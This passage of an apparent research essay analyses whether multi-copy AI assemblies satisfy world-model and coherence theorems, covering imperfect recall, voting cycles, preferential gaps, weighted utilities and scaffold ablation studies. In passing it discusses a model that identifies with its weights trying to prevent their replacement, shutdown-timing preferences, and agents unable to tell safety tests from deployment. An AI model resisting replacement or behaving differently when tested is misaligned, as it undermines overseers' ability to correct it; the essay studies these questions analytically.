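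If identical copies have no such differences, assuming a deterministic policy rules out every policy that ever succeeds on this goal. The assumption does not lower the best performance of a single agent with the full history, because some deterministic policy is always among the best. The main theorem of Richens and colleagues makes this assumption. Cifuentes's extension allows random policies but requires a failure rate below 0.5, which even the best pair of random copies narrowly misses on this goal.

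### Actions at different times

In the theorems, the agent takes one action at each time step. The copies in the repair system aren't synchronized, so the first worker may start and finish several test runs while the second drafts a correction.

We can put the copies on common steps if each action of the assembly lists what every copy does, with "wait" for those still busy. *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025) defines a *decentralised* environment in this form. The environment accepts an action from each of several parties and returns a separate observation to each, and every party updates its own memory. For the repair system, the state would also have to include unfinished work. Otherwise the chance that the tests pass at the next step would depend on a half-written edit missing from the state.

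Alternatively, we can list all the events in the order they happened. This produces a single stream of actions, but the copy that acts fifth may know nothing about the first four actions, or even that there were four. Carminati and colleagues exclude absentmindedness by assuming that players always know how many actions have already taken place. A worker that starts with a fresh context often doesn't know this.

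This can matter even when only one copy runs at a time. Suppose the control loop calls a worker twice with identical text, and the worker has to run the tests on the first call and submit its correction on the second. A deterministic worker does the same thing both times, so it always fails. A worker that picks between the two actions at random gets the order right a quarter of the time. In a longer version by Berker and colleagues, a player has to choose one action n/2 times and then another n/2 times, with no memory of earlier rounds. The best chance of success is 2^(−n), or about one in a thousand for ten rounds. If the prompt included the round number, the player could succeed every time.

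Giving the copies a fixed order helps with some tasks. In *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (2025), robots act one after another, and each receives a message from the one before it. This would solve the two-file problem, because the second copy could take the file the first didn't take. It wouldn't help with the two bits, because the first copy would still have to answer without knowing the second copy's bit.

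### Finding the best plan

The best plan is easy to find in these small examples, but not in general. If a single player has perfect recall, a computer can find the best plan in time polynomial in the size of the tree. The problem is NP-hard with imperfect recall, so no efficient general method exists unless P equals NP. Finding an answer accurate to within a fixed fraction of the range of payoffs is also NP-hard. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) show that finding the exact best plan remains hard even without absentmindedness, in trees only three levels deep with three actions per information set.

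The difficulty depends on what the members don't share. Carminati and colleagues describe it with a number k, which measures how much information some members have and others lack. Their method represents a team's plans in a structure whose size is at most proportional to

N(b + 1)^(k + 1),

where N is the number of nodes in the original tree and b is the largest number of actions at any decision. For 1,000 nodes and two actions, the formula gives 81,000 for k = 3 and about 177 million for k = 10. Gimbert and colleagues discuss a class of problems that a computer can solve efficiently, in which players forget only their own past actions and remember everything they learned from chance. Copies that all see the same test results but not one another's edits might come close to this.

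An easier aim is to find a plan that no change at a single decision can improve. Like the company that settled on model A with scaffold 1, a player who accepts such a plan may miss a better one. *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows there is no limit to how much better the missed plan can be.

In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested methods of both kinds on 61 problems. Some problems model an AI agent that can't tell a safety test from deployment. Others resemble the game Battleship, except that the player forgets every shot that missed. The rest are random trees. The commercial program Gurobi guarantees the best plan if it finishes, but it finished on only 28% of the problems. It failed on simulated safety tests with more than 100,000 nodes and on other problems with more than 20,000.

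Methods that look only for local improvements did much better. The paper's main finding concerns *regret matching*, which gives more probability to actions that would have done better in earlier rounds. One version of it converged on 90% of the problems, compared with 72% for ordinary gradient descent, and was often many times faster. On one problem with 1,800 nodes, it found the best plan in 0.03 seconds, while Gurobi took 2 minutes and 40 seconds. A carefully tuned variant of gradient descent converged on 98% of the problems, but regret matching more often found the plan with the highest payoff. The researchers also constructed a problem on which all the local methods reach an arbitrarily bad plan.

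None of the three families of problems involves a team of copies working in parallel, so the results are only indirect evidence about assemblies. They suggest that engineers could often find good plans for small assemblies without being able to prove the plans are optimal. Regret measured against such a plan may be too low. If an assembly succeeds 48% of the time and the best known plan succeeds 50% of the time, its regret appears to be 0.04. If an undiscovered plan would succeed 60% of the time, its true regret is 0.2.

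### Regret against which optimum

The theorems about world models compare a policy with the best policy that has the full history. For an assembly, that best policy belongs to a central controller that sees everything any copy sees. The two-bit example shows that an assembly can do much worse than this controller only because its copies don't share information, even if every copy plays as well as it can.

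The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to any failure rate below 1, so a regret of 0.5 on one goal might not matter. But the chances of success multiply over a sequence. If the copies have to swap new bits correctly ten times in a row, they succeed on average once in 1,024 attempts, and their regret is 0.999. At depth 10 and P = 0.5, the theorem's bound on the error in a transition probability is then about 7.5, which is useless because such an error can't exceed 1.

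The either-or goals in the proofs are easier to meet. Copies that share nothing can eventually complete the attempts, like Cifuentes's blind agent, if each moves at random independently, because every combination of their actions will eventually occur in every state. They need knowledge only for their first joint action, which commits them to one of the alternatives. If they can choose well, the assembly meets the condition on these goals despite its poor communication.

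This suggests a way to test a particular copy. In Nayebi's version of the theorem, the tester can pick any two actions to represent the two alternatives. For an assembly, the tester could pick two joint actions that differ only in the second worker's output, so the second worker would have to make the commitment alone, before receiving any message. If the assembly had low regret over the whole set of goals, the second worker's own policy would determine the transition probabilities. This follows from the theorem's definitions, but someone would have to try it on a real assembly.

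One could also change the standard of comparison. Let V_D be the best chance of success for any set of separate rules, one for each copy, in which each copy uses only the information that reaches it. The assembly's decentralised regret is then

(V_D − V) / V_D.

For two copies that output their own bits, this is zero.

Low decentralised regret has a consequence for each copy. Let V_i be the best chance of success that the assembly could reach by changing only copy i's rule. Changing one rule can't achieve more than changing all of them, so V_i is at most V_D, and

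(V_i − V) / V_i ≤ (V_D − V) / V_D.

If an assembly succeeds 45% of the time and V_D is 50%, its decentralised regret is 0.1. Each copy then has a regret of at most 0.1 in an environment that includes the other copies. The existing theorems for hidden states could apply to each copy separately, if their other conditions hold. The argument requires copies that can follow different rules, because changing the rule of one identical copy changes it for all of them.

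The knowledge a copy needs, in this sense, may be mostly about its partners. In the two-bit example, the copies succeed half the time if both output their own bits or if both output the opposite of their own bits. They always fail if one copy follows the first convention and the other follows the second. A copy's rule therefore shows which convention it fits, but nothing about the other copy's bit.

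The lower standard thus makes low regret easier to achieve, less informative, and harder to check. A computer can efficiently find the central controller's best plan if the tree is small enough to write down, but finding V_D requires planning with imperfect recall, which is NP-hard.

A standard between these two would be the best policy with the same communication channels as the assembly. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) provides a suitable model, which includes a shared memory called a blackboard. If the blackboard is always empty, the model reduces to the ordinary decentralised one. In the repair system, the notes file would be the blackboard, and the standard would be the best possible use of that file.

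No published selection theorem appears to use either of these standards. The recent theorems by Nayebi and by Yamin and colleagues concern one agent with one history. *DICE* (2026) analyses regret in groups of language models, but as a total that accumulates while they learn. It finds that this regret can keep growing even if good joint policies exist, because nothing makes the models settle on the same one. That result concerns what causes regret in a group, whereas a selection theorem would have to establish what structure a group with low regret must contain.

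## Assemblies whose parts prefer different things

The teams in the last section shared one payoff. Suppose instead that the three copies in the repair system have the same weights, but their prompts give them different roles in choosing a correction for the hotel's program. Correction A changes one line, B rewrites the function that counts nights, and C replaces that function with a public date library. The first copy is instructed to keep changes small, so it ranks the corrections A, B, C. The second has to make the code easy for the hotel's programmers to maintain, and ranks them B, C, A. The third prefers widely tested code, and ranks them C, A, B because A keeps most of the old function and B is entirely new.

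Each copy's ranking is consistent. Whether the assembly also has consistent preferences depends on how it combines them.

### The coherence theorems

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known coherence theorem. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options with known probabilities of various outcomes. One can represent a chooser as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms.

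| Axiom | Requirement | What it presupposes about the chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any X and Y, the chooser prefers one of them or is indifferent | Something settles every comparison |
| Transitivity | A chooser that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z | One standard governs all comparisons |
| Independence | A chooser that prefers X to Y still does so after mixing each with the same chance of Z | What might have happened instead doesn't matter |
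| Continuity | If the chooser prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse | No consideration outweighs all others absolutely |

An assembly can easily violate independence and continuity. It might regard two copies' favourite corrections as equally good but prefer to toss a coin between them because that is fairer, which independence doesn't allow. If one copy checks for security faults and no gain in speed can outweigh even a tiny risk of a fault, the assembly violates continuity.

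The link to exploitation comes from *money-pump arguments* rather than from the theorem itself, which doesn't involve losses. These arguments describe a series of trades that leaves a chooser worse off by its own standards. For example, someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X might pay a little for each swap and end up with the original item. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends such arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but finds the case for continuity weaker.

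Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), objects that AI safety researchers have conflated these two kinds of result. A money-pump argument isn't a theorem, because it needs assumptions about how the chooser behaves during the trades. The complete class theorem is about *dominated* strategies (those that some alternative beats in one respect and matches or beats in every other), but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms also assume completeness.

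### A vote that goes in circles

Suppose the assembly has drafted correction A. The control loop then lets the copies vote on switching to another draft. Each switch costs 1 in computing fees, which is too little to change any copy's vote.

| Proposed switch | First copy (A, B, C) | Second copy (B, C, A) | Third copy (C, A, B) | Majority rule | If any copy can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A to C | Against | For | For | Switch | Keep A |
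| From C to B | For | For | Against | Switch | Keep C |
| From B to A | For | Against | For | Switch | Keep B |

Under majority rule the assembly ends up with A again and has paid 3. This is a case of *Condorcet's paradox*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces to the Marquis de Condorcet's work of 1785. Every copy voted for two of the three switches but would rather have kept A for free. No utility function fits the assembly's choices, since it would have to rate C above A, B above C, and A above B. If the loop allows one switch in each of twenty rounds, the assembly pays 20 and finishes with B, one switch short of returning to A.

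Foresight helps the assembly in this series of offers. Suppose the copies know which offers are coming and know that a refusal ends the voting. A majority then refuses the second switch, because accepting it would lead back to A, and two of the three copies prefer C to A. The assembly stops at C after paying 1.

A different series of votes can be used to exploit the assembly even when its copies look ahead. The assembly can take A for a fee of 1, or continue. If it continues, it can take B for free, or continue again to a free choice between A and C. C would win that last vote, so the copies treat the second vote as a choice between B and C, which B wins. The first vote is therefore between paying for A and getting B for free, and A wins. The assembly pays for A although it could have reached A for free.

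Other voting rules also have defects. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining the rankings of two or more members over three or more options satisfies all five of a set of plausible conditions. The *Borda count* gives an option 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. All three corrections get 3 points, so the assembly has no reason to pay for a switch. But the Borda count can reverse its ranking of two options when members change only where they rank a third, which violates one of Arrow's conditions. The original repair system avoids cycles by giving the lead the final say. This is a dictatorship, which Arrow's conditions rule out, but it makes the assembly's preferences as coherent as the lead's.

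### A committee with vetoes

An assembly can also avoid exploitation without having a utility function. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes a committee that accepts a change only if no member objects. Under this rule, the three copies refuse every switch, keep A, and pay nothing.

This committee isn't indifferent between A and B. Suppose somebody improves A slightly by adding a comment that all three copies like. An indifferent chooser would now prefer the improved A to B. The committee still won't switch from B to the improved A, because the second copy objects, or from the improved A to B, because the first does. A utility function that represented these refusals as indifference would have to give B the same value as both versions of A, even though the committee prefers the improved A to the original. Thornley calls this kind of missing preference a *preferential gap*, and it violates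 completeness.

Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. The smallest committee that can represent a group's preferences often has fewer members than the group. For example, a committee of two, with one member ranking the options A, B, C and the other ranking them C, B, A, would refuse exactly the same switches as the three copies do. A single copy with preferential gaps could also behave like a committee. An assembly's preferences therefore don't show how many parts it has.

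### Whether the gaps would last

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind about such committees. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that the members would gain by agreeing in advance to give up some vetoes.

In their example, John and David share a pizza and accept a new topping only if both prefer it.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 1 | 2 | 3 |
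| John's utility | 2 | 3 | 1 |

John blocks switches from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks switches from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy. They could sign a contract under which each sometimes gives up his veto, with probabilities chosen so that they end up with anchovy as often as before.

Suppose David and John get mushroom 40% of the time, anchovy 40% and pepperoni 20% without the contract. If the contract moves ten percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and ten from anchovy to pepperoni, the shares become 30%, 40% and 30%. David's expected utility rises from 2.0 to 2.1 and John's from 1.8 to 1.9. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that members have an incentive to keep making such contracts until the group maximises a single utility function.

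Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch and acknowledge several gaps. The members may fail to agree on how to divide the gains, or may expect different offers and so disagree about which contract is fair. John and David are also short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell think this combination is realistic if a designer, evolution or a training process sets the preferences beforehand.

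The dispute matters for safety because Thornley has proposed building AI systems with a preferential gap between being shut down earlier and later, so that they wouldn't spend resources to influence the timing. If capable systems tend to complete their preferences, the gap might not last.

Thornley had already described a policy by which a chooser with gaps in its preferences can avoid money pumps, which is never to choose an option worse than one it has turned down. The chooser has to remember what it rejected, so in the repair system, copies that start with fresh contexts could follow this policy only if the notes file listed the rejected drafts.

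In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen develops a more general rule, under which the chooser compares whole plans, discards any it likes less than another available plan, and picks freely among the rest. Petersen proves that this rule avoids dominated plans under a wide range of conditions. Unexpected new options can force the chooser to act as if it had filled some of the gaps in its preferences, but not all of them. If the options fall into k groups and the chooser can compare options only within a group, it can still choose freely among at least k options.

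Wentworth replied in the comments that the preferences still get completed, just at the start. Once the chooser has picked a plan, it acts as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen answered that the same chooser might pick a different plan if it faced the same options again, so one can't infer a complete ranking from a single choice.

Both points could be true of the repair system. Suppose it compares whole plans, including random mixtures of them, and rejects any plan if another is better for one copy and no worse for the others. Any plan it accepts maximises some weighted sum of the copies' utilities, so within one repair the assembly may look like a single utility maximiser. In the next repair it may pick a plan that fits different weights. Wentworth and Lorell's contract fixes the weights in advance, which Petersen's rule doesn't require.

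### Acting on a weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, a group's utility has to be a weighted sum. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies the theorem to artificial agents. Every member's preferences must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and so must the group's. The group must also be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, a condition called *Pareto indifference*. Then

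V_group = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ,

where V_i is member i's expected utility, the w_i are fixed weights and c is a constant.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain why the utilities add up. Suppose that each of two copies has a utility of either 0 or 1. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get 1 or both get 0. In another, it decides which copy gets 1 while the other gets 0. Each copy has an even chance of 1 in both lotteries and is therefore indifferent between them, so the group must be too. If U(x, y) is the group's utility when the copies get x and y, and U(0, 0) is 0, it follows that

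U(1, 1) = U(1, 0) + U(0, 1).

The two terms on the right are the copies' weights. An assembly that especially wants to avoid disappointing both copies at once would prefer the second lottery and so violate Pareto indifference.

Weighted sums prevent the voting cycle. Suppose the three copies rate the corrections on a common scale from 0 to 10.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 10 | 6 | 0 |
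| Second copy | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Third copy | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum with equal weights | 14 | 16 | 13 |
| Sum with the first copy counted twice | 24 | 22 | 13 |

With equal weights, the assembly switches from A to B and then stops, provided the gain of 2 is worth the fee, even though two of the three copies prefer A. If the first copy gets double weight, the assembly keeps A. Someone has to choose these weights and decide what makes a 10 from one copy comparable to a 10 from another.

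When there are only a few options, saying that an assembly acts on a weighted sum of its members' utilities may tell us very little. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out that if the members' utilities are varied enough, some weighted sum matches any possible utilities for those options. The ratings above are varied enough, so even an assembly that gave C a utility of 10 and the other two options 0 would fit, with weights of about −0.37, 0.22 and 0.93. The first copy's negative weight means that pleasing it would count against an option. Excluding negative weights requires a stronger condition. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk require that an option be better for the group if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else.

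Harsanyi's theorem also can't show that an assembly is coherent, because it assumes the group is coherent. The majority-rule assembly violates the premise of transitivity, and the committee with vetoes violates the premise of completeness. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) generalises the theorem to incomplete preferences, such as the committee's, and represents them by values that aren't always comparable. For the committee, such a value could be the list of the three copies' expected utilities. One list is at least as good as another only if it is at least as high in every entry.

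### Same weights, different prompts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that all members use the same probabilities. Copies with the same weights would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information, but their contexts differ.

Suppose one copy has read files that make it 90% sure the fault concerns leap years, and another has read files that make it 90% sure the fault concerns time zones. A risky correction will achieve the first copy's aim if the fault concerns leap years and the second copy's aim if it concerns time zones. A safe correction has a 70% chance of achieving each aim. Both copies prefer the risky correction, because each expects it to have a 90% chance of achieving its own aim. But exactly one of them will be right, so the risky correction will achieve exactly one aim, while the safe correction will achieve 1.4 on average. An assembly that gives the aims equal weight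 and uses any single set of probabilities would therefore choose the safe correction, even though both copies prefer the risky one. If the copies first pooled what they had read, they might agree on the probabilities and on the safe correction.

Members must also discount the future at the same rate for the group to be consistent over time. Pitis gives the example of an agent that can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5, and its value halves with each day of delay. Work is worth 0.3, and its value falls by a tenth with each day of delay. Adding the two gives the following values.

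| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But the same plan is best again tomorrow, so the agent never works, which is the worst of the four plans. Pitis proves that when discount rates can differ, no group preference can in general satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, Pareto indifference and consistency over time. Letting the rewards depend on the past avoids this problem. In the repair system, one copy might prefer quick answers for customers and another a well-organised program. The assembly could postpone the reorganisation after every complaint unless the notes record that it has already done so.

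The weights in Harsanyi's formula also belong to one set of preferences, because the theorem assumes a single fixed profile of individual rankings, as Weymark (2012) explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*. If an engineer rewrites the second copy's prompt, the theorem doesn't require the assembly to keep the old weights. The model parameters that all three copies share don't determine Harsanyi's weights either, because the copies' disagreement comes from their prompts and the scaffold determines how to resolve it.

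### Whether selection would remove the cycle

An assembly that pays 3 to return to its first draft does worse than one that keeps the draft, so we might expect selection to remove the cycle. According to Wentworth, such predictions require that the available strategies be varied enough to include a better one and that the selection process be able to find it.

The outcome of selection depends on what it can change. Developers who compare scaffolds could replace the majority vote with a weighted sum, or they could just prevent the loop from returning to a draft it has abandoned. With the second change, the assembly would switch from A to C and from C to B, then stop after paying 2. The majority would still prefer A to B, but nobody could make the assembly pay for another round. Selection can therefore stop the losses without making the preferences coherent.

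Training the weights inside a fixed scaffold can change how the copies vote, though not the voting rule. If the reward depends only on the finished repair, the copies may learn to ignore their roles and vote for whichever correction usually earns the most. The cycle would then disappear because the copies would no longer disagree. But if the engineer assigned the roles to get separate checks on the code, those checks could be lost too.

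Selection may also miss a rare cycle. If one repair in a thousand goes through a full cycle at a cost of 3, the average loss is 0.003 per repair. If scores vary between repairs with a standard deviation of 5, developers would need about 2.8 million repairs to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.003. The score may also leave out the loss. If A, B and C all pass the tests and the score ignores computing fees, an assembly that goes in circles scores as well as one that doesn't. In the money-pump argument, a loss is defined by the chooser's own preferences, but selection depends on the developers' score.

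Selection could even favour majority rule over the committee with vetoes. The committee loses nothing to cycles, but it keeps a poor first draft whenever one copy likes it. If majority rule replaces a poor draft with one worth 10 more in one repair in a hundred, it gains 0.1 per repair on average, far more than the 0.003 it loses to cycles. This doesn't contradict the coherence arguments, since a third rule might do better than both, though selection would have to find it.

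### Preferences that depend on time and history

DragonGod objects that the coherence theorems assume fixed, complete and path-independent preferences. This objection applies even to systems that are hard to exploit, such as financial markets, the example in the review of Wentworth's 2021 post. Assemblies often violate all three assumptions. The committee with vetoes shows that a system can have incomplete preferences without being exploitable.

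Preferences change when an engineer edits a prompt. If the assembly pays to replace A with B on Monday, then pays to return to A on Tuesday because the hotel now wants the smallest change, nobody has exploited it. The two payments show that its preferences are cyclic only if those preferences stayed the same in between.

Path dependence often comes from something an observer can't see. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth gives the example of a market where past trades have changed each trader's wealth, so the market may respond differently to the same prices. The notes file can have a similar effect on the repair system. If the file records that the hotel had trouble with a library last month, the assembly may reject C today but accept it from another hotel with an identical program. Wentworth solves this by including the hidden information in the description of each state, so the two hotels count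 as different cases.

If this solution is extended to include the complete history in the description, the assembly never returns to the same state. Having A after three switches is then a different outcome from having A at the start, and some utility function rates it higher. The majority-rule assembly could be described as maximising that function even while it pays 3 in every round. The theorems therefore restrict behaviour only if somebody first decides which differences in history count as differences in outcome. For the assembly, that means deciding whether the contents of the notes file are part of the outcomes or only part of how it chooses between them.

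## What changes when parts are removed or swapped

Engineers often measure what a part contributes by running the system without it. If the repair system fixes 70% of faults with its notes file and 50% without it, the file adds 20 percentage points in that system. The same file might add nothing with a different model, or in a system that already has another tool. To find out, an experimenter has to try the parts in many combinations.

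### Every combination of five components

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested five common components of a scaffold, each a short block of text in the model's prompt. Three blocks instruct the model to plan before each action (planning), track what it has confirmed and what is missing (memory), and assess each new observation (reflection). The structured reasoning block sets a format for each step, and the tool block defines commands for searching, looking up a keyword and submitting an answer.

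Each of the five components can be present or absent, which gives 32 combinations. Liu tested all of them with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on 100 questions each from HotpotQA, whose questions require several pieces of information, and GSM8K, a set of maths problems. Liu also tested all 32 on HotpotQA with the larger Llama-3.1-70B. Two Qwen2.5 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 were tested on some of the combinations.

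Scores on both tests run from 0 to 1. HotpotQA's score measures how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer, and GSM8K's is the share of correct answers. The table gives results from single runs.

| Components | HotpotQA, 8B | HotpotQA, 70B | GSM8K, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools only | 0.284 | 0.369 | 0.22 |
| Tools and reflection | 0.212 | 0.441 | 0.33 |
| Tools, structured reasoning and reflection | 0.271 | 0.441 | 0.43 |
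| All five | 0.210 | 0.372 | 0.24 |

Over ten runs, the 8B model averaged 0.233 on HotpotQA with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components, a statistically significant difference. For the 70B model, the gap between the best combination and all five components was smaller and not significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about the same with tools alone (0.396) as with all five (0.398).

A component's effect can depend on the model and the task, which makes it hard to give the component a fixed value. Adding reflection to tools lowered the 8B model's ten-run average on HotpotQA from 0.233 to 0.193, but it raised the same model's score on GSM8K and the 70B model's score on HotpotQA.

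Within a single model and test, Liu finds the contributions mostly additive. A formula that gives each component a fixed contribution accounts for 92% of the variation among the 8B model's 32 scores on HotpotQA. It also predicts combinations left out of the fitting better than a formula that includes interactions between pairs. However, the presence of tools alone explains about 86% of the variation. Combinations with tools average 0.204, and those without average 0.043. The evidence for fixed contributions from the other four components is therefore much weaker.

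The difference also exaggerates what tools contribute. Only the tool block contains the command for submitting an answer, so a model without it loses both the search function and the standard way to respond.

Some of the interactions may be due to chance. In single runs, adding structured reasoning to tools lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, but adding it to tools, planning and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254. Over ten runs, these four components together averaged only 0.170. In the table for GSM8K, adding reflection to tools and then adding structured reasoning improves the score at each step and leads to the best combination, which contradicts Liu's warning that anyone who adds one component at a time will get stuck at tools alone.

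Even so, the experiment is evidence against crediting competence to the weights alone. The 8B model's weights were the same in all 32 combinations, yet its HotpotQA scores ranged from 0 to 0.284. A claim about the model's regret therefore has to specify the prompt. But the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that a more capable model may depend less on its scaffold, at least on questions that allow only four steps. The experiment doesn't test a notes file, because the memory component is only an instruction to keep track of things and stores nothing outside the model's context.

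### Interchangeable modules

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpec*, compared working memory systems along with methods of reasoning and reflection. In their framework, every module receives and returns data in a fixed format, so an experimenter can replace one without rewriting the others. They used four simulated environments:

- DeliveryBench, in which the agent delivers orders around a city for profit
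- ALFRED, in which it follows household instructions
- MiniGrid, a set of small two-dimensional puzzles
- RoboTHOR, in which it looks for objects in realistic rooms.

On DeliveryBench, GPT-5 mini earned an hourly profit of 8.54 with a basic memory and ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning with action. Replacing the basic memory with MemoryBank, which keeps raw records, summaries and general lessons, raised the profit to 30.67. With a method that plans first and then acts, the same replacement raised it from 6.18 to 26.78. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, better memory helped less, and its effect was less consistent. Memory also mattered less in MiniGrid, where tasks are short.

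Many failures happened because the agent lost track of the task. In one ALFRED run, the agent put a pillow in place, then mistook it for the next one to move and kept picking it up and putting it down. Nayebi's memory theorem concerns situations like this, where similar views require different actions depending on what happened earlier.

Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on DeliveryBench to train two versions of a small model with four billion parameters. One version learned from ordinary interaction. The other also summarised its history after every eight actions and based later decisions on the summary. The researchers then put both versions and the untrained model into the same six scaffolds.

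| Scaffold | Untrained | Ordinary training | Training with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | −3.07 | 5.80 | 5.48 |
| Multi-agent reasoning, basic memory | −3.20 | 7.87 | 6.56 |
| ReAct, basic memory | 0.00 | 5.62 | 5.83 |
| ReAct, OpenClaw memory | 3.36 | 4.79 | 6.57 |
| ReAct, MemoryBank | 2.90 | 4.03 | 7.07 |
| ReAct, DynamicCheatsheet | −2.89 | 5.02 | 8.27 |

Training helped in every scaffold. But after ordinary training, the model did worse with each of the three richer memories than with either ReAct or the basic memory. After training with summaries, it did better with all three richer memories.

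Chen and colleagues conclude that developers should train a model together with the scaffold it will use in deployment. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because neither version of the model trained with any of the three richer memories, and the summaries only resemble what those memories supply. The result also comes from one small model in one environment, and the model with ordinary training did better in the multi-agent scaffold.

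Giving a model a new memory changes the text it receives, and training may not have prepared it for such text. This possibility weakens the argument that a model keeps its competence when it moves from one product to another.

Neither experiment shows where a world model is located. If the repair system does worse without its notes file, the file may have contained the success rates of various edits, or only a reminder to compare edits, which led the model to use success rates already encoded in its weights. An unchanged score is also ambiguous. If both the notes and the control loop's log record that a fault concerns leap years, deleting only one of them makes no difference.

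The scores aren't measures of regret either, since a profit of 30.67 could be close to the best possible or far below it.

### Telling a model what it is

Researchers can also keep every part and change only how the prompt describes what the model is. *The Artificial Self* (Douglas and colleagues, 2026) describes several boundaries a language model could draw around itself. It could identify with its weights, a single conversation, all the copies running at once, a succession of related models, or a character that appears in many of them. It could also identify with a situated system, which includes its prompts, tools and memory.

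Douglas and colleagues report that telling a model to adopt a different coherent identity can change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals. For example, a model that identifies with its weights might try to prevent their replacement, while one that identifies with the succession of models could regard the replacement as part of growing older.

They also found that models generally prefer coherent identities. In one experiment, a prompt gave the model an identity, and the model then rated how much it would like to switch to each of several others. A self-contradictory version of the weights identity received the lowest ratings.

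In a later replication, posted on a forum, the experimenter wrote self-contradictory versions of all six identities and collected 29,400 ratings from five models. Every coherent identity still had a higher average rating than its contradictory counterpart. But the models often preferred to keep a contradictory identity when a prompt had given them one. That identity had the highest average rating in 36 of 48 set-ups and the second highest in the others. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 contributed most to this result, because they preferred their starting identity in every set-up. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions, but sometimes found reasons to keep the identity anyway.

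These experiments test how a model describes itself, which is weaker evidence about the theorems' unit. If the second worker's prompt said that it was all three copies at once, it still wouldn't have access to the first worker's test. The prompt could change its policy, and so its regret. For example, in the game with two files, identical copies told they are a collective might start choosing at random, which would raise their chance of success from zero to one half without changing the information each copy receives.

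A self-description also doesn't determine how many units there are. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) makes a similar distinction about welfare, where two systems can have the same functional self and still be separate candidates for moral concern. A model can also keep endorsing a contradictory identity, so the description it prefers may be one that no system could fit.

### A direct test

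A better test would apply the recovery procedures of the world-model theorems to several candidate units and compare the results. No published study appears to have done this with language-model agents. *From Word to World* (2025) tests how well language models predict the next state of text-based environments over many turns. It finds strong evidence that they can serve as world models, although their reliability depends on the environment's complexity and on how much behaviour the data cover. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) compares agents that can use an explicit model of the environment's transitions with language models that act on written descriptions of the state. Neither paper infers transition probabilities from an agent's choices. A model might give the correct probability when asked but not use it when choosing what to do.

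The test could use an environment like the one in the experiment by Richens and colleagues, with 20 states, 5 actions and at most five possible results per action, presented as text. Developers would first train the assembly there on long-term goals, using its normal scaffold, and let it fill its notes file. A tester would then freeze the weights and examine three units:

1. the bare model, with a prompt that describes only the goal and the current state
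2. the model with its notes file
3. the full assembly, with the notes, the tools and all three copies.

For each transition, the tester would offer either-or goals like those for the sticky door and record the first action that leaves the unit. Reading the notes or consulting another copy would count as an internal step. With 25 attempts per goal, k has 25 informative values, so testing all 500 possible transitions would take 12,500 queries. Richens and colleagues suggest a binary search for the point where the agent's choice changes, which would take about five queries per transition, or 2,500 in total.

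Twenty-five attempts correspond to a goal depth of 51. Much deeper goals would probably add little, because the error in the experiment by Richens and colleagues hardly fell beyond depth 50.

Since the tester knows the true probabilities, they can also calculate a minimum for regret from the first action. Suppose one alternative has a 90% chance of success and the other 10%, and the unit picks between them at random. It can succeed at most half the time, so its regret is at least 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 0.44. To measure regret fully, the tester would have to let each unit carry out a sample of the goals.

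The four views of the unit lead to different expectations.

| View | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone is the unit | The bare model has low regret and accurate probabilities, and the other parts add little | The bare model does no better than guessing, even with a familiar prompt format |
| Only the whole assembly is the unit | Regret is low and the probabilities are accurate only when all parts are present | A smaller unit does just as well |
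| The boundary depends on the observer | Several units qualify, depending on which inputs and actions the tester counts | One unit stands out in every environment and with every reasonable choice of interface |
| Selection produces useful parts, not agents | No unit has low regret on deep goals, although the assembly does its usual work well | Some unit has low regret on a wide range of deep goals |

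The observer-dependent view would be the hardest to refute, because its defenders can always propose another interface. None of these results would refute Drexler's claims about drives, because the tester supplies the goals.

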